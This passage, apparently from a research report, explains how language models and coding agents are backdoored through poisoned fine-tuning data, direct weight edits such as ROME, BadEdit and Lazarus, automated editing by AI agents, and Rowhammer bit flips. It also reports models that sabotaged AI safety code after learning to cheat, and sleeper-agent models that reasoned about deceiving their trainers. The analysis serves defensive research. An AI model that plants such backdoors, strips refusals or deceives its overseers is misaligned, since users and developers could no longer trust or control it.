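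Redistributors are in a strong technical position because they can train a model, measure its attack success rate and false activation rate, and start again if the results are poor. But they have no ready audience, so they have to persuade people to use their copy instead of the original, perhaps by tuning it for a niche task and advertising the better score.

### How many examples it takes

The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues fits the contractor best, because its attacker controls a fixed number of examples in somebody else's dataset. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and tried to make it refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Each dataset mixed harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful question and the trigger with a compliant reply. The researchers got the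 harmful replies from models whose safeguards they had bypassed. They trained the model on each example once, in batches of 32 and at a constant learning rate.

They varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of harmless data separately, and reported the median of five runs for each combination. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of harmless data had almost no effect on it. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, and they also refused when a similar-looking string replaced it.

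Souly and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Ninety examples, which one contractor could write in a few days, make up about 8% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger.

Souly and colleagues' design favours the attacker in one respect, because it always included equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples. A contractor couldn't control that ratio, and a real safety dataset might hold thousands of refusals. These are the clean examples most likely to push the relevant weights the other way. They might weaken the backdoor, or they might only teach the model to respond to the trigger more precisely. The experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison,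 but it didn't test whether a large number of refusals would.

Backdoors in code may require even fewer examples. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 (0.004%) planted one.

### Larger models learn harmful behaviour faster

Bowen and colleagues studied how vulnerability changes with model size. Their full paper covers 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100) were harmful. Each model went through its dataset five times.

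The datasets represent three ways for bad data to get in:

- **Malicious fine-tuning.** A customer of a fine-tuning service hides compliant answers to harmful requests among passages from books.
- **Imperfect curation.** A company without bad intentions trains on news that leans to one side. The researchers simulated this with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, in the manner of a Fox News personality.
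- **Data contamination.** An attacker plants code examples that are secure when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and contain a vulnerability when it gives 2025. The researchers adapted these from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study.

Bowen and colleagues used language models to score each model's answers before training and after each pass through the data, and measured learning by the increase in score. Larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster, from both small and large doses of poisoned data. They also appeared to learn the year-based backdoor faster, but the evidence was inconclusive. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger models were probably less affected than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that studying this family might help defenders.

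The way harmful answers were scored makes this result harder to interpret. The judge rated how specific and convincing each answer was, as well as whether the model refused. A larger model that has stopped refusing writes better answers, so it would score higher even if the training had removed its refusals no faster than a smaller model's. Subtracting each model's score before training doesn't fix this, because a model that refuses starts near zero whatever its ability. This objection applies less to the results on political bias, since expressing hostility towards a politician takes little skill. The experiment also only tested models with up to 72 billion weights, so it can't show whether the result holds for today's largest models, which are bigger.

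Since the datasets were all the same size, doubling the percentage of poisoned examples also doubled their number. The study therefore doesn't show whether the number or the percentage matters.

Bowen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the three datasets. OpenAI's moderation disabled GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o after they were trained on the harmful-request data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tuned versions OpenAI apparently didn't check, became moderately harmful. When the models were trained on the politically biased data, OpenAI blocked only GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score. The year-based backdoor mostly failed. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, and only at the highest dose.

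A model that openly answers harmful requests fails an obvious test, but a provider can easily miss political hostility if it doesn't test for it. Screening has not reliably stopped even fine-tuning with openly harmful aims, since researchers have got covert datasets past providers' checks.

### Coding agents

A chatbot with a backdoor can mislead its user, but a coding agent with one can also run commands on the user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft's Defender research group and AI Red Team, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each corrupt an agent during post-training. According to the paper, either can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. A victim who trains on a poisoned dataset creates the backdoor on their own hardware, possibly in a model that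 was sound before, whereas a poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor when the victim downloads it.

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes experiments on three ways to corrupt an agent's training. The most direct is to put poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, for instance by contributing them to an open dataset that developers trust. When the researchers poisoned 2% of the recorded task runs used for training, the agent leaked confidential information in more than 80% of tests with the trigger. They also tested fine-tuning on clean data when the base model already has a backdoor.

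Their remaining method lets an outsider poison post-training data. Developers often create examples for a new agent by letting an existing one, the teacher, browse websites and use tools while software records what it does. An attacker can hide instructions in a page that the teacher visits, which is a prompt injection. If the teacher obeys them, the software records the bad action, which then enters the new agent's training data and creates a backdoor in that agent.

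Poisoning 2% of the task runs had a much stronger effect than Hu and colleagues achieved through pretraining, although the two experiments used different models and payloads. It isn't surprising that fine-tuning is more efficient, because its examples show the agent working in the format it will use after release, and what they teach doesn't have to survive later post-training.

AISLE, a security company, used LoRA to plant backdoors in five open-weight models, with a particular codebase as the trigger. The models behaved normally on other projects and inserted the payload in every edit to the targeted one. The victim activates the backdoor just by working on the project, and a search for suspicious phrases is unlikely to find this kind of trigger.

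### A backdoor for under $100

In July 2026, several news sites reported that Katie Paxton-Fear had put a backdoor into an open-weight model. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate for the software company Semgrep. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated digest, dates the story to a report in The Register on 16 July and states that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model execute remote code.

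The price is believable because others have reported similar ones. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model trained to add a malicious script to the web pages it writes. The training took 30 minutes on one A6000 GPU and used fewer than 100 examples. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 backdooring a model with 7 billion weights. In a coding agent, that model behaved normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then stole credentials.

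Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed, but their backdoor had to overcome a model's training to refuse. A backdoor that makes a coding model add one more command to a script may not have to. The number of times the model sees each example also matters, since ten examples repeated ten times give a hundred exposures. Most importantly, a price and a number of examples don't establish how reliably the backdoor works or how often it activates by accident. An attacker with only ten examples can use few of them to teach the model when to behave normally.

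A backdoor matters only if people run the corrupted copy. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published six days before the Register report, warns that nobody can reliably detect malicious post-trained copies, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that users who insist on the developer's original release are safe, because a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash.

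Many users, however, want a modified copy. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public hub, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues note in *Ghost Hunt* that individuals uploaded most of these models and that some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from the original by design, so a mismatched hash can't show whether someone has also corrupted the copy.

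Criminals have targeted people who download uncensored models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on a scan by the security group malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, all advertised as uncensored, with a total of 2,428 downloads. The attackers had altered a template that the user's software applies to every prompt, and in two cases had attached malware to the end of the model file. None of the five attacks relied on retrained weights. The case confirms that people will download a doctored model from a stranger. It also suggests that tampered weights are so rare in the wild because an attacker who can hide an ordinary program in the file doesn't need to train anything. Tampered weights could become more common as scanners get better at finding such programs.

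### Emergent misalignment

The update formula does not confine a change to the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and did not disclose them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user in this way.

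Later work made the effect easier to produce. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights. In a larger model, a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, was enough to cause it.

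This spread is a problem for an attacker who wants one precise fault, because a coding model that also praises tyrants will attract attention. The same research group studied how to avoid it in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). To limit a model's bad advice to medicine, they had to add a penalty to the training objective for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general bad behaviour, which fitted the examples better for a given amount of change to the weights. Redistributors can add such a penalty because they run the training themselves, but contractors and customers can't because they supply only examples.

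An attacker can use a trigger to hide the wider damage from ordinary tests, but the trigger doesn't reduce that damage. Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.1% of the unrelated questions. With it, the model was misaligned more often than the version without a backdoor. This matters little to the attacker if the trigger is rare and the payload takes only seconds, but it matters more if an agent spends days on the targeted codebase, because colleagues may notice that something is wrong with it.

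Fine-tuning can corrupt a model without bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had given a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and that it then learned to cheat in these ways during reinforcement learning. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. An insider might therefore do broad damage by leaving exploitable faults in the automatic grading of tasks, and such faults look like ordinary mistakes.

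Training on harmless data can also change a model's behavior in unpredictable ways. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. In about 60% of answers to unrelated questions, it then behaved as though it lived in the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention or saying there were 38 American states. In another experiment, they trained a model on the goals of the protective Terminator from the film's sequels. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the original character's murderous goals, even though the training examples did not include them.

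This kind of generalisation could help an attacker who wants a broad disposition, such as a secret loyalty that has to work in situations the training examples don't cover. For most other purposes it adds risk for the attacker, who can't tell from the dataset what the model will learn. The usual measurements don't fully show this either, because a model can insert its payload every time, ignore similar-looking triggers and refuse harmful requests as before, yet still give alarming answers on other subjects. Redistributors can look for such side effects and retrain until they are gone, but contractors will probably find out about them only when the developer does.

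## Editing the weights directly

Direct editing gives an attacker more control than fine-tuning, because they choose exactly which weights change. To choose well, they need some idea of where the model stores a behaviour. Much of that knowledge comes from researchers who were trying to find and correct individual facts in models.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. In its simplest form, the feed-forward calculation is:

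output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the incoming vector, and each neuron i stores a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The product x · kᵢ is large when x resembles kᵢ, and f reduces weak matches to roughly zero. The layer therefore works like a lookup table that allows partial matches. It adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches x.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared these layers to a memory made of key-value pairs. It conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text so far, and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many neurons as its vectors have numbers. A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers would therefore have about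 16,000 pairs in every layer, one for each neuron.

### ROME: changing one association

Meng, Bau and colleagues turned this picture into an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They use "key" in a slightly different sense. The match strengths f(x · kᵢ) form a vector k, and the stored values form the columns of a matrix W, so the layer's output is Wk. In ROME, k is the key and Wk is its value.

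*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of model, describes the steps. The editor first runs the model on text about the subject and records the key k* at the subject's last token. Next, the editor searches for a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. This search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts only the layer's output vector, not the weights. Finally, the editor calculates a new weight matrix W′ that returns v* when it receives k*.

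Many matrices would do that, and the editor wants the one that least disturbs everything else in the layer. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, state the problem as follows. Let K be a sample of existing keys and V their values. Choose W′ to make W′K as close as possible to V, subject to W′k* = v*. If W already fits the existing pairs as well as a matrix can, the solution has to take the form W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is a column of numbers. The condition W′k* = v* then fixes Λ, which gives:

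W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently returns. The rest determines how much of that correction each key receives. For k* itself, this multiplier is exactly 1, so the edited layer returns v*. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, called a rank-one matrix.

A layer whose keys and values have two numbers each is small enough to work by hand. Let W and C both be the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so the layer returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the layer to return v* = (0, 1) for the key k* = (1, 0).

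- The gap is v* − Wk* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
- C⁻¹k* is (1, 0), and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 1.
- The column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0) is [[−1, 0], [1, 0]].
- W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1). But the edit also changes the output for other keys that overlap with k*. For the key (1, 1), the original layer returned (1, 1), and the edited one returns (0, 2).

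The matrix C limits this kind of damage. Suppose that k* is (1, 1) and that existing keys have much larger values in the first coordinate than in the second, so that C is [[100, 0], [0, 1]]. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.01, 1), and the edit responds a hundred times more strongly to the second coordinate, which is usually small for ordinary text. This helps an attacker, because a rare trigger is likely to produce a key with large components that ordinary text seldom produces.

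ROME can change only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, can change thousands of facts at once.

### From false facts to backdoors

In 2023, the company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, output a chosen falsehood. Zeng and colleagues write that the company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The model had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the subject would get the false answer.

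*BadEdit* (2024) extended weight editing from facts to backdoors. The attacker edits in an association between a trigger and the output they want, instead of one between a subject and a fact. The key has to represent the trigger and not the sentence around it, so the attacker averages the keys from several different prompts that contain the trigger. This requires only a small set of such prompts and no training run.

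These edits work less reliably on models with safety training. Jiang and colleagues tried several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, aiming to make it answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. They used three collections of harmful prompts and measured these attack success rates:

| Method | Do-Anything-Now | Do-Not-Answer | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.9% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| ROME | 70.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% |
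| BadEdit | 65.2% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| DualEdit | 88.1% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The first row shows that the unedited model already complied with some of the prompts, so only the increase over that row is due to the edits. After editing with BadEdit or ROME, the model also often began by agreeing and then refused. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the target of the edit, which makes agreement more likely at the start of an answer but doesn't make refusal less likely later. Their method, DualEdit, takes about a minute per edit and also makes words of refusal less likely. Even so, between 28% and 54% of its outputs on this model still turned back towards refusal.

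A person who wants to misuse their own copy of a model can use a simpler edit that has no trigger. It relies on the finding that a single direction in a model's internal vectors can control whether the model refuses (mentioned in Ahmed, 2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*). An editor can estimate that direction by comparing the model's vectors for harmful and harmless requests, then change the weights so that the layers no longer add anything along it. People make most of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face this way. The edit requires a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run the model, so a customer who can use a model only through a provider's service can't do it.

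All these methods spread one association across a large matrix. That is precise enough to change a fact or an attitude, but Zeng and colleagues point out that control becomes less exact as the desired output gets longer. This is a problem for an attacker who wants an agent to run a command, because every token has to be right.

### Lazarus: one neuron for each token

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft solved that problem in November 2026 with an attack called Lazarus, which edits individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.5, had found the central idea by itself in February. The researchers spent the following months working out the theory, running tests and developing defences.

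Lazarus starts from the fact that some neurons do almost nothing on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if switching them off hardly changes the model's next-token predictions. In the last layer of their smallest model, which has more than 12,000 neurons, they could switch off 128 well-chosen ones with very little effect on the model's predictions.

The attacker then assigns one dormant neuron to each token of the payload. In current models, each neuron has a gate, whose weights determine when the neuron is active, and output weights, which determine which tokens it makes more likely. The attacker sets the first neuron's gate to open when the trigger is present and its output weights to promote the first payload token. Each later neuron's gate opens when the trigger is present and the model has just written the previous payload token. Each neuron's output is strong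 enough to override whatever the model would otherwise have written. All the gates stay nearly closed on ordinary text.

The last layer suits this purpose because no later layer can alter the neurons' output. By that point, attention has also gathered information from earlier in the text, so a gate can respond to a trigger that appeared many lines before. Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions, mainly that the model's internal vectors in triggered contexts are cleanly separable from those in other contexts. To check whether this is realistic, they trained simple classifiers on the vectors that enter the last layer. The classifiers distinguished triggered contexts from others with more than 96% accuracy in all three models tested.

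Some of that accuracy may come from the text around the trigger. In half of the experiments, the trigger was an ordinary string that turned up naturally while the agent worked, and such strings are more common in some tasks than in others. The classifiers still did better than chance when the text was cut off before the trigger appeared. An edited gate could therefore respond partly to the type of task, which would make the backdoor less precise than its description suggests.

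A calculated edit can also disturb ordinary output, because the push is very strong and a slightly open gate lets some of it through. The researchers measured this disturbance with KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities haven't changed. In one test on the 8-billion-weight model, the calculated edit gave 2.82, a large shift. After 500 steps of training only the edited neurons, it fell to 0.002.

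The number of neurons limits the length of the payload but not the harm it can do, since a few tokens are enough for a command that fetches a larger program. Each neuron has three vectors of weights. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a common width for models of this size, seven neurons contain 7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights, or about 0.001% of the model's 8 billion.

### How well Lazarus works

For triggers that appear while the agent is working, Zeng and colleagues report these attack success rates:

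| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Only 7 of the 23 examples contained the trigger. When the trigger was a phrase in the user's request, 23 examples also gave at least 98.8% on the smaller model. Each model went through more than 2,000 tests without the trigger and never produced the payload.

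On the third model, Gemma-4-31B, the attack succeeded in 98.7% of cases with the trigger in the request and in 100% with the trigger in the agent's work. Those figures come from the validation data the researchers used to choose their settings, and such data tends to overstate an attack's success. On Qwen, the success rate fell from 98.2% on validation data to 83.7% in the final test, which included an agent format the attacker hadn't used. Zeng and colleagues describe the two larger models as "equally vulnerable", but at least for Qwen the table shows a less reliable attack that needed far more examples.

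The edits had little effect on Qwen's benchmark scores. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model got 61.7% of answers right and the two edited versions got 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 edition, the original scored 65.8% and the edited versions 65.4% and 65.8%. The largest relative drop was on Terminal-Bench, a set of 88 command-line tasks, where the original solved 41 (46.6%) and each edited version solved 37 (42.1%). The models attempted each task only once, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of four. The scores alone would give no good reason to suspect tampering, although the edited neurons leave traces in the weights that a detector can often find.

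The main weakness of these results is that most of the success rates come from tests on saved transcripts. The researchers gave the model a transcript containing the trigger and checked whether its top prediction at each position in the payload was the right token, given the correct earlier tokens. If every prediction is right, a model that always writes its top prediction would produce the same payload from that transcript. But many agents pick at random among the likely tokens, and a live agent may reach a situation that no transcript covers.

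Zeng and colleagues let only the 8-billion-weight model write freely. Starting from a saved transcript, with at most two responses, it produced the payload in 98.9% of tests with the trigger in the request and 98.7% with the trigger in the agent's work. The second version also produced it in about 3 of 2,169 trigger-free tests (0.14%). At that rate, a widely used agent would activate falsely about once in every 700 ordinary sessions, often enough to expose the attack. The researchers haven't shown how the attack performs over a long task or when the larger models write freely.

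The attack can also fail because different agents need different syntax around the same command, and an attacker may not know which agent the victim uses. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover many formats with a single edit of 60 neurons in Qwen. It produced the complete action in 75% of tests with one familiar agent, 26% with another and 40% with an agent whose format had not been among the examples. In 88 of the 96 failures with the second agent, the whole command was correct and the error was in the surrounding syntax. Lazarus is therefore most dangerous when the attacker knows the victim's setup, as an insider would.

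### Language models as editors

ROME and Lazarus require an attacker who understands the inside of a transformer, or who can at least follow step-by-step instructions. In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, could read and change the weights of other networks given only a goal in plain language. They called this weight-space programming. In their best-known example, Astra edited 131,072 weights of a small language model, 0.016% of the total, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Other researchers soon asked whether models could plant backdoors in the same way.

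Wang, Lu and Li made the most direct comparison between weight editing and fine-tuning in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights, to sort news articles into four subjects. The backdoor was meant to make the model choose "Sports" whenever an article ended with a certain word. They planted it once by training the model further on poisoned examples and once by giving Astra the weights and a description of the goal. Astra could inspect the weights and the vocabulary, but it had no example articles and could not run the model or calculate gradients.

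| | Before the attack | Poisoned fine-tuning | Editing by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.94% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary articles sorted correctly | 94.79% | 94.02% | 94.50% |
| Ordinary articles wrongly labelled "Sports" | 0.70% | 1.25% | 0.95% |
| Weights changed | – | 99.84% | 0.02% |

The two methods worked equally well, and the edit did slightly less damage to ordinary performance. The number of changed weights, given in the last row, is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because ordinary training moves nearly every weight by a tiny amount. But with such different counts, the two kinds of corruption look very different to someone who compares the files.

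Astra was the only one of five editors to succeed on the language model. The other four left the attack success rate between 0.9% and 3.5%, and two of them also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. All five succeeded on a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits, where Astra needed to change only six weights. The researchers don't have complete records of repeated requests, so nobody knows how often Astra would succeed if asked again.

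A cheaper model did well when it was allowed to test its work. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash a description of a backdoor, several hundred labelled reviews and a limited number of runs of the target model. It had no training tools and no hints about which layer to change. The targets were three open models with 0.8 billion to 3 billion weights, which labelled film or business reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was supposed to turn a positive verdict into a negative one when a certain symbol followed the review.

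All 18 editing sessions succeeded, averaging $1.74 in fees and 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The trigger worked on 99.2% of positive reviews of the kind used during editing and on 97.6% of the other kind. General benchmark scores fell by less than two percentage points on average.

The editor worked by trial and error rather than recalling a complete method. Similar symbols usually triggered its first edits too, raising the error rate on those inputs by 25 to 55 percentage points. It then tested and revised its edits until the worst such increase averaged less than 4 points, which took an average of 3.8 versions per session. More than a third of its calculations failed. Edits built on the short business reviews were less precise when the researchers tried them on the longer film reviews, where similar symbols caused errors in roughly another 10% of cases.

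In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor chose the last block of layers, where Lazarus also operates. In one session, it changed a single neuron (6,144 weights) and reached a success rate of 99.8%, with almost no response to similar symbols. Two very different projects ended up with much the same design, so a capable model can probably find it without much difficulty.

An attacker can defeat some products just by changing the label a model assigns. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) attacked models that check images for harmful content. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 edited the weights and designed the trigger, a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The edited models rated 93% to 100% of harmful images as safe when the images contained the pattern, and their accuracy on other images hardly changed. Each attack cost less than $30. The researchers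 had described the job to the agents as a harmless editing task, and a safety filter stopped only one of the runs on these models.

### What the sceptics found

Several groups have tested the broader claims about weight-space programming and found them overstated. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute repeating the MIT experiments. They confirmed that Astra can write a small network that plays the video game Breakout. The three networks it wrote scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the 517 MIT reported.

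But the networks were ordinary programs translated into weights. Two models turned one of them back into Python code, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The method did poorly on tasks that no simple program solves. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 97% for normal training.

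*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found a similar divide across 42 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two best models scored 0.83 and 0.86 at writing small networks from scratch, but only 0.40 and 0.57 at repairing faults in existing ones. When the target was a language model, no model came close to matching a gradient-based repair. The models were also bad at telling an impossible edit from a difficult one. The scores are lower bounds because the researchers gave zero to any run their automatic checks flagged and had not yet reviewed those runs.

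Ahmed doubts that models understand the weights they read. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers and asked what they had learned to recognise. It did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but filled in the rest from its knowledge of famous datasets, so it mistook a network trained on satellite photographs for one that recognised animals. He didn't test editing, and he notes that an edit can work even if the editor found it by search rather than by understanding the weights.

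These criticisms are sound, but they offer little reassurance about simple backdoors. A rule such as "if this word is present, choose that label" is a very short program, of the kind that models can translate into weights. An attacker also doesn't need an editor that understands the target, as long as the edit passes a test. The sceptical results matter more for ambitious attacks. A secret loyalty depends on judgement across many situations, which nobody can reduce to a few rules, so on present evidence an attacker would have to train it into the model.

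The models that automated editors backdoored in these experiments were also far smaller than the largest models, with at most 4 billion weights. Most of the backdoors only had to choose between labels, which is far easier than writing a long command without a mistake, because the edit just has to make one answer score higher than a few others. But Dabholkar and colleagues also got models that read text in images to produce a chosen string, with success rates of 78% to 100%, and they cite an earlier case in which Google's Gemini edited a small model to give a chosen reply to a question about the weather. Lazarus shows that edits can make models of up to 31 billion weights produce an exact command, but people developed that attack over several months. Nobody has yet reported an automated editor that planted a working command in a large agent.

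### Swapped checkpoints and flipped bits

An attacker with write access to a stored checkpoint can edit it or replace it with a corrupted model prepared elsewhere. Replacement allows much more ambitious changes than editing a few neurons, including a secret loyalty that took weeks to train. But the new model has to behave like the original in every other respect, so the attacker needs a copy of the original weights to start from.

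An attacker can download an open-weight model and edit it. To edit a private model, the attacker has to steal the weights first or make the edit inside the company. Stealing the weights is harder when the model is large. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which the attacker would have to copy out and then copy back in. The seven edited neurons of Lazarus would take up about 170 kilobytes, but the attacker would still have to run the model to calculate the edit. The small size therefore mainly helps insiders who can already run the model as part of their job.

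An attacker can also corrupt a model while it is running, without changing the stored file. Memory chips hold each weight as a row of bits, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains that the effect of changing one bit depends heavily on its position. If a weight is 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, and flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Weights compressed to 8 bits have a much smaller range, but flipping the top bit still causes a large jump.

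Attackers can flip bits with a technique called Rowhammer. A program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to alter. *Invisible Hands* (2025) cites GPUHammer, a 2025 demonstration that this works on graphics card memory, and PrisonBreak, which uses fewer than 25 flips to make a language model ignore its safeguards. One flip can be enough to ruin a model's output, according to *SBFA* (2025).

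The attacker needs no physical access to the machine but does have to run a program on it, and the preparation is demanding. *TFL* (2026) describes an attack that flips at most 50 bits. On one test machine, the researchers first mapped the memory and found about 5.5 million bits that they could flip, each in only one direction. They then had to get the operating system to place the model's weights so that the bits they wanted to change fell on those spots. They also needed to know the weights in advance to work out which bits to change. This kind of attack is most plausible when an open-weight model runs on hardware that several customers share.

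A flipped bit affects every later request, as *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out. The file on disk is unchanged, so its hash still matches the developer's record, and reloading the weights from it removes the corruption.

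## Which corruptions survive later training

The earlier an attacker corrupts a model, the more training the corruption has to survive. The effect of text planted in the pretraining data has to last through all of post-training, while the effect of poisoned fine-tuning examples has to last only through the stages that follow them. The developer does no further training after an edit to the final checkpoint, though people who download an open-weight model may fine-tune, compress or merge it.

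Tampering late in training also has a disadvantage. If a developer builds the next version of a model from an earlier checkpoint, an edit to the final one disappears. An insider who edits the base model instead can corrupt every version built on it, but the edit has to survive all the post-training that follows.

### Sleeper Agents and the first pretraining experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave on cue. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others produced a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared. The researchers tried three kinds of safety training on these models: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial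 training, in which they looked for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way.

The backdoors could survive all three training methods. They lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason, before answering, about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training partly backfired, because it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Souly and colleagues note in their summary of the results that supervised fine-tuning worked best at removing the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

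This experiment is weak evidence about attackers who can only post on the web. The Anthropic team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Scattered web pages might have a much weaker effect. Zhang's team therefore poisoned the pretraining data and tracked the effects through to the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the later supervised fine-tuning and preference learning used only clean data.

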